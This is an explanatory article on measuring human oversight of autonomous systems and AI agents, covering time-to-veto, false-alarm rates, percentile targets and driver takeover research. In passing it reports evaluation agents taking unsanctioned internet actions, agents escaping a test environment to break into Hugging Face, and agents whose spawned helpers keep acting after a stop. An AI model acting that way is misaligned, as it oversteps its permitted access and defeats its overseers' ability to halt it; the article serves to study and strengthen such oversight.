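# Measuring human control of autonomous systems: time-to-veto, false-alarm rate and incident response compliance

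## What do the three indicators measure?

A supervised autonomous system acts on its own while a person watches and can stop or override it. Examples include a car that steers itself while the driver watches and a chemical plant that runs automatically while an operator monitors it. A newer example is the AI agent, a program built on a language model that carries out tasks such as writing code or paying invoices. Supervision makes these systems safer only if the person can notice a bad action, stop it in time and deal with any damage.

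Three indicators measure human control of autonomous systems. Time-to-veto is how long it takes to stop an action. The false-alarm rate is how often the monitoring software flags actions that were harmless. Incident response compliance is how often an organisation handles an incident within the time its rules allow.

### Approval and veto

A supervisor can approve each action beforehand, or let the machine act and step in when something looks wrong. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018), a mathematical model of how people and automation share decisions, distinguishes these arrangements by what happens when the person does nothing, for example because they have left the room. With a human "in the loop", the system engages an identified target only if the person authorises it, whereas with a human "on the loop", it goes ahead unless the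 person aborts. The model treats the person's information and judgement as the same in both cases.

A veto is a human action that stops or reverses something a system is doing or about to do. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) sets out ten levels of automation, from fully manual to fully automatic. At level 6, the computer allows the person a limited time to veto an action before it acts. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a framework for software security, builds on that scale. It reserves the veto arrangement for reversible actions with limited consequences that a person has authorised in advance as a class. The supervisor can halt the machine in real time and audits a sample of its actions afterwards.

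In practice, developers of AI agents combine these arrangements. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of how developers build such agents, describes approval before consequential actions, review of results before the agent continues, and escalation, where the agent runs freely until a risk signal makes it halt and ask. Escalation differs from a veto arrangement because the agent waits for an answer, so a slow supervisor delays the agent but does not allow the flagged action to proceed. The two can be confused because under escalation the person hears only about exceptions.

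Cost discourages organisations from having a human approve every action. In *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, published in The Business Times, Wei You Pan of the database company MongoDB cites a McKinsey finding that human oversight made up 70 to 75 per cent of the variable running costs of a bank's AI customer-service agent. The share will differ elsewhere.

### Control and oversight

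*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) distinguishes "control" from "oversight", terms that laws and research papers often use interchangeably. It defines control as operational measures that people take before or during a system's operation to prevent a failure. Oversight happens after the fact, or at the level of policy and governance, and involves detecting failures, repairing them or creating incentives to avoid the next one. The paper calls the two together "supervision".

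Manheim and Homewood distinguish control from oversight, but an alert that leads to a veto involves both. They class anomaly detection, where software alerts a person when something is off, as a preventive form of oversight, but add that it prevents nothing unless the person then has a control to use. The boundary also depends on what counts as the system. An inspector at the end of an automated production line exercises oversight if the line is the system, but is part of its control if the system includes the inspector. The distinction still helps with the indicators, because time-to-veto is about control, while much of incident response (reporting, review, repair) is oversight.

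Most other writers use "oversight" more broadly, and in law and psychology the term usually includes the veto. The EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS, 2025) counts real-time monitoring and intervention as oversight. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines it as deliberate human activity that combines monitoring with intervening. The paper distinguishes three layers: a real-time layer, where someone corrects single outputs; a systemic layer, where developers retrain or redesign the system; and a compliance layer, where officers enforce rules and contracts.

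### One bad action, from start to finish

Suppose an AI agent makes 10,000 payments a day for a company, and 10 of them are bad, such as a transfer to the wrong account or payment of a forged invoice. The company's software holds each payment for 60 seconds before it becomes irreversible. A separate program, the monitor, flags payments that look suspicious, and one supervisor can veto them. Following one bad payment through this process shows where each indicator applies.

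| Event | In the payments example | Indicator |
|---|---|---|
| Bad action begins | The agent submits a payment on a forged invoice | The 60-second hold starts |
| Monitor flags it | An alert appears on the supervisor's screen | Time-to-veto starts; the false-alarm rate concerns alerts on harmless payments |
| Operator notices, judges and vetoes | The supervisor sees the alert, checks the invoice and presses "cancel" | Time-to-veto is running |
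| System stops | The software cancels the payment | Time-to-veto ends |
| Incident is contained | Staff suspend the agent and look for similar payments | Incident response compliance |
| Incident is reported and reviewed | Staff inform those who must know and find the cause | Incident response compliance |

**Time-to-veto** is the time from a stated starting event, usually the alert, until the system has stopped. The veto window runs from the alert until nobody can stop or undo the action, so it is shorter than the 60-second hold whenever the monitor takes a few seconds to raise its alert. The system may also keep running after someone presses the stop button. In October 2025 an AI gun detector at a high school in Baltimore County flagged a student holding a bag of Doritos. Staff looked at the footage and cancelled the alert within about two minutes, according to Bureau of AI's *Canceled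 AI Gun Alert Still Brought Armed Police*. Police came anyway, in at least six patrol cars by the account of four students who later sued. If time-to-veto were measured only to the cancellation, this case would count as a quick success. Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, an opinion piece on military systems, gives a hypothetical example of the same failure in software, in which an operator suspends a logistics system and sees a confirmation while a second agent keeps issuing changes through another service.

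An alert that calls for a veto but gets none within the veto window is a non-response. Non-responses have no time-to-veto, so an average over completed vetoes leaves them out, and an organisation has to count them separately.

**The false-alarm rate** is the share of harmless actions that the monitor flags. Its counterpart is the hit rate, the share of truly bad actions that the monitor flags, and the miss rate is the share that it lets pass:

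- false-alarm rate = harmless actions flagged ÷ all harmless actions
- hit rate = bad actions flagged ÷ all bad actions
- miss rate = 1 − hit rate

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), an introduction to software that monitors a machine's main controller and intervenes before it does something unsafe, treats false alarms as Type I errors and missed detections as Type II errors. How many of each a designer can accept depends on their consequences. Pilots came to trust Auto GCAS, which steers an aircraft away from the ground when a crash is imminent, only because it almost never activated unnecessarily. In a lift, a false alarm is a small nuisance because it only reopens the door needlessly, but a missed detection is more serious because the door closes on a passenger.

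People also use "false-alarm rate" to mean the share of alerts that are false. This is a different quantity because it divides false alarms by all alerts instead of by all harmless actions, and the two can differ greatly when bad actions are rare. The share of alerts that are true is called the predictive value of an alert.

**Incident response compliance** is the share of incidents for which people took every required step within its time limit. The limits come from an organisation's own procedures, contracts and, in some cases, the law. A team that contains an incident in minutes but files its report a day late is therefore scored the same for that incident as a team that did nothing.

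### Means, medians and percentiles

A list of veto times needs a summary, and the choice of summary matters a good deal. Here are ten invented veto times in seconds, in ascending order:

4, 5, 6, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10, 12, 133

The mean is the sum divided by the number of cases, or 200 ÷ 10 = 20 seconds. Nine of the ten vetoes were faster than that. Without the one long delay, the mean would be about 7.4 seconds. The median is the middle of the ordered list. With ten values, it is halfway between the fifth and sixth, which is 7.5 seconds, and it would still be 7.5 if the slowest veto had taken an hour.

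The median describes the ordinary case well but does not reflect the slow one, while the mean combines the two into a figure that matches neither. Human response times are typically skewed in this way. A high percentile measures the slow end directly. The 95th percentile, or p95, is the value that 95% of observations do not exceed, and p99 is the same for 99%. In this list, only 90% of the vetoes took 12 seconds or less, so p95 and p99 are both 133 seconds. With ten observations, both are just the slowest case, which is why high percentiles need a lot of data.

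If the system had held its actions for only 60 seconds, the last veto would have come too late and the case would count as a non-response, which a mean of 20 seconds does not show.

### Measurements, indicators and targets

The 133 seconds is a single measurement, taken for one alert. An indicator summarises many measurements by a fixed rule, such as the median time-to-veto over all of a month's alerts that called for a veto. People use it as a sign of something they cannot observe directly, in this case whether the supervisor will be able to stop the next bad action. A target adds a threshold, such as a 95th percentile no higher than 30 seconds, which reflects a judgement about how much delay is acceptable.

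Percentiles can be used to rank people or to set targets, and the two uses are easy to confuse. *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024) graded participants in a control-room alarm experiment as optimal, good or poor by percentiles of the time they took to clear a critical alarm. These grades compare participants with one another, so some would be "optimal" even if everyone was too slow for the plant. A target has to be based on how much time the supervised process allows, such as the time before a tank overflows or a payment becomes final.

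Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe, but none of the three indicators measures harm. A supervisor who vetoed every alert within five seconds without reading any of them would still have a short time-to-veto.

### A new label with older relatives

"Mean time-to-veto" is a recent label, and no standard, law or research paper appears to define it. Companies that sell tools for AI agents use similar terms. Future AGI recommends logging the "mean time to override". A trade glossary, NHIMG's *Oversight latency window*, describes the interval between an agent's decision to act and the moment a person can actually stop it, and notes that definitions vary between vendors. The scoring framework in Varyon's *Quantifying Human Oversight* (2026) multiplies five factors, including "intervention latency", to produce an oversight score. The score is zero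 whenever a person needs longer to intervene than the action takes to become irreversible.

Research on the subject uses other terms. In automated driving, takeover time runs from a takeover request or a critical event until the driver intervenes. Popular Science's *People are bad at taking over from autonomous cars* reports on one such study from the University of Southampton. In process plants, alarm response time has several definitions. The control-room experiment measured three times separately: reaction time for the operator's first control action, response time for the last action in the relevant area, and recovery time for clearing the alarm. *Common Metrics to Benchmark Human-Machine Teams (HMT)* (2020), a review of measures for human-machine teams, likewise lists "intervention response time" separately from "mean time completing an intervention".

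Security teams measure time to contain, which is how long it takes from detecting an incident until it can no longer spread. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, gave an example in July 2026. During a cybersecurity evaluation, agents took unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs. Eurasia Review reports that the institute noticed unusual data transfers, then ended the runs and isolated the machines within an hour.

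These figures are evidence about time-to-veto, but they don't measure it directly. A driver's takeover time ends when the driver acts, even if the car is still heading for a barrier, while time-to-veto ends only when the system has stopped.

### Why rules now ask for such evidence

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, such as those that employers use in recruitment or that help run critical infrastructure. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design these systems so that the people in charge can monitor them, can disregard, override or reverse their output, and can halt them in a safe state with a "stop" button or something similar. Those people must also stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestions. The article sets no time limit for stopping and no acceptable rate of false alarms.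 It requires only that oversight be "commensurate" with the system's risks, autonomy and context. Other countries have legislated too. Vietnam's AI law, for example, bans disabling the mechanisms of human control, according to the World Economic Forum's *Why the future of AI governance depends on human judgment*.

Article 14 does not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the original start date of 2 August 2026. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices and lifts. These dates are fixed even if the technical standards are not ready, as Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out.

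There is no settled way for a company to prove that its supervisors can intervene. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) compares checklists with empirical tests. A checklist is simple to apply, but a company could complete it without reducing the risk, and no checklist could cover every relevant skill, shift length and working condition. The three indicators are empirical measures.

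Much will depend on the European standards, because the law presumes that a system conforming to them meets the matching requirements. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service keeps up to date, reports that by October 2026 the standards bodies had finished only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. The standard on human oversight is still a draft. The contents list in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the German edition of that draft, includes a clause headed "Reaction timeframe", one on alert-triggered intervention, and one on cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible. Public comment on the draft closed on 7 October 2026.

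## How is time-to-veto measured, and how fast are people?

A limit on reaction time means little unless people agree when the clock starts and stops. Suppose that in the earlier example, the agent submitted a bad payment at 0 seconds and the alert appeared on the supervisor's screen at 5 seconds. The supervisor was busy with something else and looked at the alert at 14 seconds, reached for the mouse at 16, then checked the invoice and clicked "cancel" at 31. The payment system confirmed the cancellation at 34 seconds. The table gives the length of this veto under nine definitions.

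| Clock starts when | First movement (16 s) | Deliberate input (31 s) | Confirmed stop (34 s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hazard begins (0 s) | 16 s | 31 s | 34 s |
| The alert appears (5 s) | 11 s | 26 s | 29 s |
| The supervisor sees the alert (14 s) | 2 s | 17 s | 20 s |

Time-to-veto, measured from the alert to the confirmed stop, was 29 seconds. The 60-second hold left a veto window of 55 seconds. A company could truthfully report 2 seconds or 34 seconds instead by timing a different interval.

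### When the clock starts

Time-to-veto measured from the start of the hazard includes the monitor's delay as well as the person's. In the July 2026 incident at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), the agents took unsanctioned actions between 25 and 28 July, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). The alert came on the morning of 28 July, so containment took less than an hour from the alert but about three days from the first unsanctioned action. The institute had no monitor built to watch the evaluation as it ran, and general network monitoring picked up the traffic after the fact.

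Both figures are useful because the shorter one measures how quickly staff respond, while the longer one covers the whole arrangement, including any delay before the monitor notices a problem. If the monitor misses a bad action altogether, there is no alert to start the clock, so the case is missing from veto times measured from the alert.

An incident may also produce several alerts, and the measured response time depends on which one starts the clock. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (Raftari, 2026) reconstructs how OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment that summer and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Monitoring detected port scanning, a way of probing machines for openings, on 27 June, but nobody stopped the evaluation. The agents compromised Hugging Face's systems between 10 and 13 July. OpenAI detected suspicious activity inside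 its own systems on 19 July and connected it to the break-in a day later. Starting the clock on 19 July instead of 27 June makes the response look quick because it leaves out 22 days.

Starting the clock when the supervisor sees the alert leaves out the time the alert spent waiting. This helps an organisation find out whether its people are slow to notice or slow to decide, but it overstates their control, because the agent keeps working while the alert sits unread. OpenAI's rule for the most severe alerts avoids this problem. SecurityWeek reports that responders must pause the activity unless they can prove within 30 minutes that the alert is false. An opinion piece in Gulf News on shutdown controls says the 30 minutes run from the moment the system pages the responders, whether or not they have looked. The rule sets an upper limit but does not show how fast OpenAI's staff are. The company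 eventually wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026).

Driving researchers have long had to decide which event starts the clock. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, pooled 129 studies of drivers taking over from automation. They accepted either a takeover request or a critical event on the road as the start. They excluded 16 records in which the two came at different moments, because it was unclear which one the driver had responded to. In one such experiment, the obstacle was visible three seconds before the request, so a driver watching the road could take over before the request and have a negative takeover time when measured from it.

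### When the clock stops

ISO 21959, an international document on human performance in automated driving, defines takeover time as the interval from the takeover request to the start of manual driving, but leaves open what counts as manual driving. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, found two interpretations. Some researchers measure to the first visible sign that the driver is physically ready, such as putting hands back on the wheel or pressing a button to switch to manual. Others measure to the first deliberate input, usually defined as turning the steering wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal past 10% of its travel.

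Liang and her colleagues prefer to stop timing at the deliberate input, for a reason that also applies beyond cars. Earlier experiments found that the time drivers need to get their hands and feet into position hardly changes from one situation to another, probably because the movement is largely a reflex. A measure that stopped at that point would give much the same figure for easy and hard takeovers, and would leave out the time a person spends working out what to do.

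Even researchers who measure inputs use different thresholds. Zhang and colleagues found that some studies counted any input on the pedals or the wheel, while others required a steering acceleration of more than 5 degrees per second squared. With a very low threshold, an accidental nudge can count as a takeover, and a high threshold adds time to every result. A difference of a few tenths of a second between two studies may therefore come from their choice of threshold.

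Both readings stop the clock before the car is out of danger. With software, a computer logs the click on "cancel" to the millisecond, but it can be hard to find out when everything has stopped.

This is because an agent usually acts by sending instructions to other systems. When the payments agent decides to pay an invoice, it sends a message to a payment service, which queues the instruction and carries it out on its own schedule. Ending the agent's main process leaves that message in the queue. Jobs the agent has scheduled for later and helper agents it has started under separate logins also remain. Gulf News gives a similar payment example, in which the business still has to check, after stopping the agent, whether each payment is pending, completed or still possible to stop. Stopping the agent also doesn't reverse changes it has already made to customer records.

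Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) gave similar advice on 20 August 2026 (Infosecurity Magazine, *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*). It said organisations should always be able to halt an agent immediately, which may require more than stopping its process. Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* reports that staff should also be able to cut the agent's network access quickly and interrupt its connection to the infrastructure that runs its model. These steps stop the agent from sending new instructions but do not recall any that another company's server has already accepted.

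The time-to-veto clock should run until the last affected system confirms that it has stopped. Eurasia Review similarly proposes that military programmes measure how long it takes to revoke authority across the whole deployment and reach a safe operating mode. The evidence should be records from the systems that execute the actions, and the agent should not be able to alter them.

### Alerts that nobody answers in time

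Zhang and colleagues note that drivers in takeover experiments, too, sometimes did not react, and that the reported means leave them out. An experiment also cannot record a takeover time longer than the simulated car takes to reach the obstacle. The published means are therefore somewhat too low.

In a worked example, a company runs 100 drills by planting bad payments among real ones, each with a veto window of 55 seconds. The supervisor cancels 92 of them, taking 20 seconds on average and 50 seconds at the slowest. Those times leave out the other eight payments, which go through.

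If the company drops the eight non-responses, it can report a mean of 20 seconds, well within the 55-second veto window. The 95th percentile (p95) is then the 88th fastest of the 92 completed vetoes, which might be 41 seconds, also within the window. If the company includes all 100 drills, the non-responses rank last, in places 93 to 100, so the 95th place is a non-response. The operator in that drill had not vetoed after 55 seconds, so p95 lies beyond the veto window.

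The mean is harder to correct. Entering 55 seconds for each non-response gives (92 × 20 + 8 × 55) ÷ 100 = 22.8 seconds, which still looks good but is only a minimum, because some of those vetoes might have come after ten minutes or never. The company can report the median and the 90th percentile exactly, without guessing the missing times. It can give the 95th percentile as "more than 55 seconds" and publish the 8% non-response rate next to these figures.

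Differing veto windows make it harder to estimate how many actions would go unstopped. Suppose 50 alerts had a 20-second window and another 50 had a 55-second window. In each group, the supervisor vetoed 30 actions within 20 seconds. The remaining 20 short-window actions then went through, while the supervisor vetoed 18 of the remaining 20 long-window actions before the 55 seconds were up. Counting all 22 unvetoed actions gives 22%, which overestimates the share that would go unstopped if every alert had a 55-second window, because 20 of those actions had only 20 seconds. Excluding all 22 gives 0%, because only vetoed actions remain.

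Survival analysis, which medical researchers developed for patients who leave a trial early, uses each case for as long as it could be observed. After 20 seconds, 40 of 100 actions were still running. Of the 20 that could be followed further, 2 were still running at 55 seconds, so the estimated share still running at that point is 40% × 10% = 4%. Raftari proposes survival analysis for the time it takes to contain an agent. The method assumes that the alerts with short windows would have continued like the others. That is doubtful when people hurry because they have less time, as drivers do, so it is safer to also publish the results for each window separately.

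The records should also show why each veto didn't come in time. The supervisor may have missed the alert, read it and wrongly judged the payment harmless, or clicked "cancel" too late. All of these count as non-responses because the bad action went ahead. But a louder alarm helps only with missed alerts, and it could cause more misjudgments if it leads people to rush.

Logs can also have gaps. In July 2026, after reviewing 141,006 evaluation sessions, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had reached real systems during tests. According to Raftari, the review missed a fourth incident from January, which the company found only when it examined sessions it had left out. An incident missing from the log has no recorded start or stop time and is not counted in the non-response rate.

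### How quickly drivers take over

Far more measurements come from cars than from any other system. Zhang and colleagues pooled 129 studies with 4,556 participants, published between 2000 and 2018, most of them from 2015 onwards. Nearly all the studies took place in driving simulators, and only five used a real car. In a typical experiment, the participant lets the car drive and often reads, plays a game or does a memory task. Then the car sounds an alarm or a hazard appears, and the simulator records when the participant first brakes or steers.

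The studies yielded 520 average times, one for each experimental condition. They ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds. Individual drivers varied more widely, because each figure is an average over a group.

At the extremes, a mean of 0.87 seconds came from an experiment in which participants had to brake when a conspicuous red stop sign appeared, and a mean of nearly 20 seconds came from drivers who had a 60-second countdown. Across the studies, takeover took 2.25 seconds on average in highly urgent situations, 3.03 seconds at medium urgency and 3.95 seconds when there was no hurry. Zhang and colleagues explain this by distinguishing how fast drivers can act from how fast they want to. A driver with time to spare checks the mirrors and adjusts the seat before taking the wheel. Because takeover times partly measure how much time people had, 2.72 seconds is not a human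 constant.

To find out what slows people down, the researchers first compared pairs of conditions within the same study, where other things were equal. A positive figure in the table means a slower takeover.

| Comparison within the same study | Average difference in mean takeover time | Number of studies |
|---|---|---|
| More time available instead of less | +1.35 s | 6 or more |
| Holding a device in the hand | +1.33 s | 6 or more |
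| Eyes closed instead of alert with no other task | +1.19 s | 5 or fewer |
| Surrounding traffic instead of an empty road | +0.49 s | 5 or fewer |
| Looking at something else, hands free | +0.29 s | 6 or more |
| A takeover the driver could anticipate | −0.54 s | 5 or fewer |
| A takeover request instead of none | −0.58 s | 6 or more |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s | 6 or more |
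| Sound or vibration instead of a visual signal alone | −1.41 s | 5 or fewer |

The rows with five or fewer studies, such as the last one, are suggestive at best, because the statistical test Zhang and colleagues used cannot give a significant result with fewer than six. They also fitted a model to all 520 averages to estimate each factor's effect with the others held constant. In the model's baseline, a driver who looks at a fixed screen, hears an alarm and must act urgently, with no other road users to consider, needs 2.15 seconds. Removing the sound raises the estimate to 2.66 seconds, a difference of about half a second instead of 1.41. Putting a device in the driver's hands raises it to 2.71 seconds, and lowering the urgency raises it to 3.43.

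The researchers concluded from these sizes that new kinds of alarm will probably bring only small gains, whereas preparing drivers and keeping their hands free could bring larger ones. Neither age nor mentally demanding tasks made a consistent difference, although Liang and colleagues conclude from a smaller selection of studies that such tasks tend to slow people down. The disagreement may come from the tasks used. A memory test occupies the mind but leaves the eyes and hands free, and moving the arms back to the wheel can take longer than understanding the alarm.

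### Averages and the slow tail

Conditions that slowed drivers on average also made their takeover times vary more. Across 397 conditions, the correlation between the mean takeover time and its standard deviation, a measure of spread, was 0.82 (1 would be a perfect match). The mean was 0.87 seconds for the red stop sign, with a standard deviation of 0.24 seconds, and 19.8 seconds for the 60-second countdown, with a standard deviation of 9.3 seconds. When the mean rises, the slowest responses are therefore probably getting slower too.

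The average takeover time does not show how slow the slowest responses are. Liang and colleagues report that takeover times typically have a long slow tail, and in the 14 pooled studies that gave both figures, the mean was about 12% higher than the median. Zhang and colleagues warn that collisions depend on these outliers and hardly at all on the average. For example, the takeover time of a driver who has fallen asleep might lie beyond the 99.999th percentile, among the slowest one in 100,000. Many of the experiments had about 20 participants, which is enough to estimate a mean tolerably well but gives almost no chance of including the case that causes a crash.

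For this reason, the researchers decline to use their data to set how many seconds a car should allow. They also argue that a low mean takeover time need not be a design goal, because short takeover times occur mostly in emergencies and some of the fastest involve dangerously hard braking or steering. It may be better to give drivers more time, for instance with sensors that see further ahead, and accept a higher average. Similarly, if a company lengthens the hold on its payments from 60 seconds to ten minutes, its supervisors will probably take longer over each veto but stop a larger share of bad payments.

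### Simulators, roads and drills

Reported takeovers in real traffic were faster on average. Liang and colleagues cite a 2019 analysis by Favarò and colleagues of 1,143 takeovers that four carmakers had reported. Average times ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds by carmaker. Liang and colleagues calculate an overall average of 1.14 seconds, less than half the 2.72 seconds in the mostly simulator-based studies.

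Real danger may be part of why the test drivers were faster. Zhang and colleagues expect such an effect, since participants who feel safe in a simulator have less reason to hurry. But the two groups were probably also doing different tasks. In the pooled experiments, drivers who had to keep watching the road averaged 2.14 seconds, against 2.80 for those whom the automation allowed to look away. A driver whose job is to watch a test car belongs with the first group. The makers may also have measured the time differently, which could account for some of the nearly fourfold gap between their figures. The direction of an effect, such as slower takeovers when holding a phone, is more likely to hold on the road than the exact number of seconds.

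Organisations that supervise other systems can similarly choose between drills and live data. In a drill, the organiser knows exactly when the bad action began and that it called for a veto. Drills can also produce enough cases to estimate high percentiles, which real emergencies rarely do.

The weakness of these experiments is that people learn to expect takeovers. A typical takeover took under three seconds, and the second in an experiment was a full second faster than the first. Of the 129 studies, 92 tested the same people under several conditions. Drivers who could see a takeover coming were about half a second faster. To limit this effect, *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025), a simulator study at Delft University of Technology, triggered each request at a random moment between 30 and 60 seconds after the automation took over. Participants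 could not predict the exact moment, but after the first few of their nine takeovers they knew another was at most a minute away, whereas a supervisor on an ordinary night shift may wait weeks for one.

A company can measure veto times more accurately by planting test cases in ordinary work without notice, spacing them far apart, and reporting each person's first response separately from later ones. Raftari suggests planting forbidden or ambiguous requests among those that reviewers normally approve, and recording both how often reviewers correctly refuse and how long they take. Recording both avoids counting a quick wrong answer as a success.

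Live data have the great advantage of including surprise, fatigue and competing work. But someone has to reconstruct the starting moment afterwards, and often has to decide with hindsight whether a veto was needed. Live data also include only the bad actions that somebody eventually discovered. Averaging drills and live cases together combines the faults of both. If a company ran 95 drills and had 5 real incidents in a quarter, the drills would determine almost any figure it published.

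Zhang and colleagues ask researchers to publish the time of every takeover along with the mean and standard deviation. With the individual times, readers can compute any percentile and see how many responses are missing. Companies that report veto times could usefully do the same.

### Remote operators of robotaxis

Remote operators of driverless taxis resemble supervisors of software more than in-car drivers do. They look after many vehicles, and an alert may reach them with no warning and little context. *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (2025), a design study that draws on expert interviews, describes the steps of a remote intervention. The vehicle notifies the operator while bringing itself to a safe state, usually a standstill. The operator connects to it, works out what is happening, and decides whether to drive it remotely or only advise it. In-car takeover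 times do not apply to remote operators, because the driver of a moving car has seconds to respond, while the operator has as long as the stopped vehicle can safely stay where it is.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* describes the same division of labour at the largest American robotaxi company. Waymo's agents answer specific requests from the cars rather than watching them continuously, and a car may reject their advice. This is escalation rather than veto, so the relevant measure is how long the car waits for an answer.

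Few public figures show how fast remote operators respond. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026) reports seven companies' answers to questions about their remote staff. It gives latency, the time a signal spends on the network. Average one-way latency ranged from about 100 to 300 milliseconds, with a worst case of 500 at May Mobility. Aurora and Tesla gave no figures, and none of the seven disclosed how often operators step in. Waymo's latency was 150 milliseconds to its American centres and 250 to those abroad, so even a round trip abroad takes only half a second. An operator needs far longer than that to read a street scene, and when requests are queued, the wait can last minutes.

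On 20 December 2025, a power failure darkened traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation from a remote agent that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and that a spike in requests created a backlog and delayed the answers. Waymo (2026), a filing to the California regulator, dates the surge to about 5 p.m. The company suspended its service at about 5.55 p.m. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that Waymo had roughly 70 agents on duty worldwide at any time for some 3,000 vehicles, or about one for every 43.

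The regulator counts a "stoppage event" whenever a car stands for at least 120 seconds and cannot proceed without outside help. Waymo logged 1,593 of these in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m., when 829 of its vehicles operated there. In more than 96% of cases the car eventually drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve the rest. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, puts the number of manual retrievals at 63 or more. (It also writes of more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that appears to be the number of stops, since only 829 cars were in the area.)

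These are the best public data on slow remote operators, but they don't give a distribution of response times. The count does not distinguish a two-minute wait from a forty-minute one. Waymo points out that some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, and that only a manual review of each stop could show whether the car had needed help. At a city hearing in March 2026, the company declined to say how long its disabled vehicles had obstructed traffic. City officials complained that Waymo had taken almost an hour to respond to emergency services in one case.

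The blackout also shows that a machine can do harm by waiting for permission. SFCTA reports that Waymo's vehicles delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes. A fast response is not enough either if it is wrong. In a separate case that federal investigators examined, a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign out, after a remote operator gave the car incorrect information.

### From drivers to supervisors of software

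Nobody has pooled comparable experiments on people supervising AI agents, so how much of the driving research applies to them is partly a matter of judgement. The response times measured in drivers almost certainly do not apply. A driver sits in front of a single machine, sees the hazard through the windscreen and has two familiar ways to respond. The payments supervisor must open the right record, find out what the agent has done and decide whether an unusual invoice is a forgery. Someone woken by a pager at night must first find a laptop. OpenAI's 30-minute limit and the institute's one-hour containment are hundreds of times longer than a typical takeover.

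Several of these patterns should carry over to supervisors because they come from human behavior. A supervisor's average response time will probably hide the worst cases, as a driver's does. Supervisors should respond faster in drills than in live work because they have practiced and expect an alert. They should also take longer when they have more time. Handheld devices slow drivers, and having to put aside another task may similarly slow supervisors, though the size of this effect in an office is unknown.

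When a person supervises several machines, time-to-veto also includes any time an alert spends waiting for that person to finish with another one. Takeover experiments are designed to have no such wait, but it seems to have made up much of the delay in San Francisco. Testing supervisors on one alert at a time will therefore give times that are too short for anyone who normally handles many.

Raftari proposes that an organisation compare the shortest time in which its agent can cause a harmful effect with the total time taken by the alert, the reviewer's decision and the stop mechanism, under a realistic workload with several agents running at once. If the harm can come first, a faster supervisor may not be enough, and Raftari would have the software hold the action until someone approves it.

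## How is a percentile-based target for veto speed set?

Veto times vary too much for an organisation to guarantee that every veto will come in time. It can, however, decide how many late vetoes it will tolerate and work out how fast its supervisors must then be. The procedure has six steps:

1. Find out how long the action takes to become irreversible. This comes from the supervised process, not from what staff usually manage.
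2. Subtract any machine delays that the measured veto times do not already include. The remainder is the veto window.
3. Decide what share of vetoes may come too late.
4. Turn that share into a percentile. If 1% may be late, the 99th percentile (p99) of time-to-veto has to fit inside the veto window.
5. Collect enough veto times to show that it does.
6. Repeat the exercise for each level of severity and each shift.

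### The payments example

The payments company's 60-second hold leaves a veto window of 55 seconds, because the monitor takes 5 seconds to raise an alert. The company's veto times already include the 3 seconds that confirmation takes. A company that measured veto time only up to the click would have to subtract those 3 seconds as well, leaving 52.

Suppose the median time-to-veto is 20 seconds and the times follow a lognormal distribution, so their logarithms form a bell curve. Most of the times cluster at the fast end, with a long tail of slower ones. The standard deviation of the logarithms, σ, measures the spread. With σ = 0.6, about two-thirds of vetoes take between 11 and 36 seconds.

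Every percentile then follows from the median:

percentile = median × e^(z × σ)

Here z is how many standard deviations the percentile is above the middle of the bell curve. It is 1.645 for p95 and 2.326 for p99. The mean has a separate formula.

- mean = 20 × e^(0.6² ÷ 2) = 23.9 seconds
- p95 = 20 × e^(1.645 × 0.6) = 53.7 seconds
- p99 = 20 × e^(2.326 × 0.6) = 80.8 seconds

Even with a mean veto time of 23.9 seconds, 4.6% of vetoes miss the 55-second window. The company finds this share by running the formula backwards. The window ends ln(55 ÷ 20) ÷ 0.6 = 1.69 standard deviations above the middle of the bell curve, and 4.6% of the curve lies beyond that point. If the monitor flags all 10 bad payments a day, about one every two days goes through because the veto comes too late.

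Whether 4.6% is acceptable depends on how much harm a late veto does. A company that could tolerate one late veto a month, out of about 300 bad payments, would set the tolerable share at 0.33%. It might also set different shares for different sums, since a duplicate invoice for office supplies matters less than a transfer that empties the account. The table shows what three choices would require if everything else stayed the same.

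| Tolerable share of late vetoes | Percentile that must fit the window | Median needed with a 60-second hold | Hold needed with a 20-second median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | p95 | 20.5 s | 59 s |
| 1% | p99 | 13.6 s | 86 s |
| 0.1% | p99.9 | 8.6 s | 133 s |

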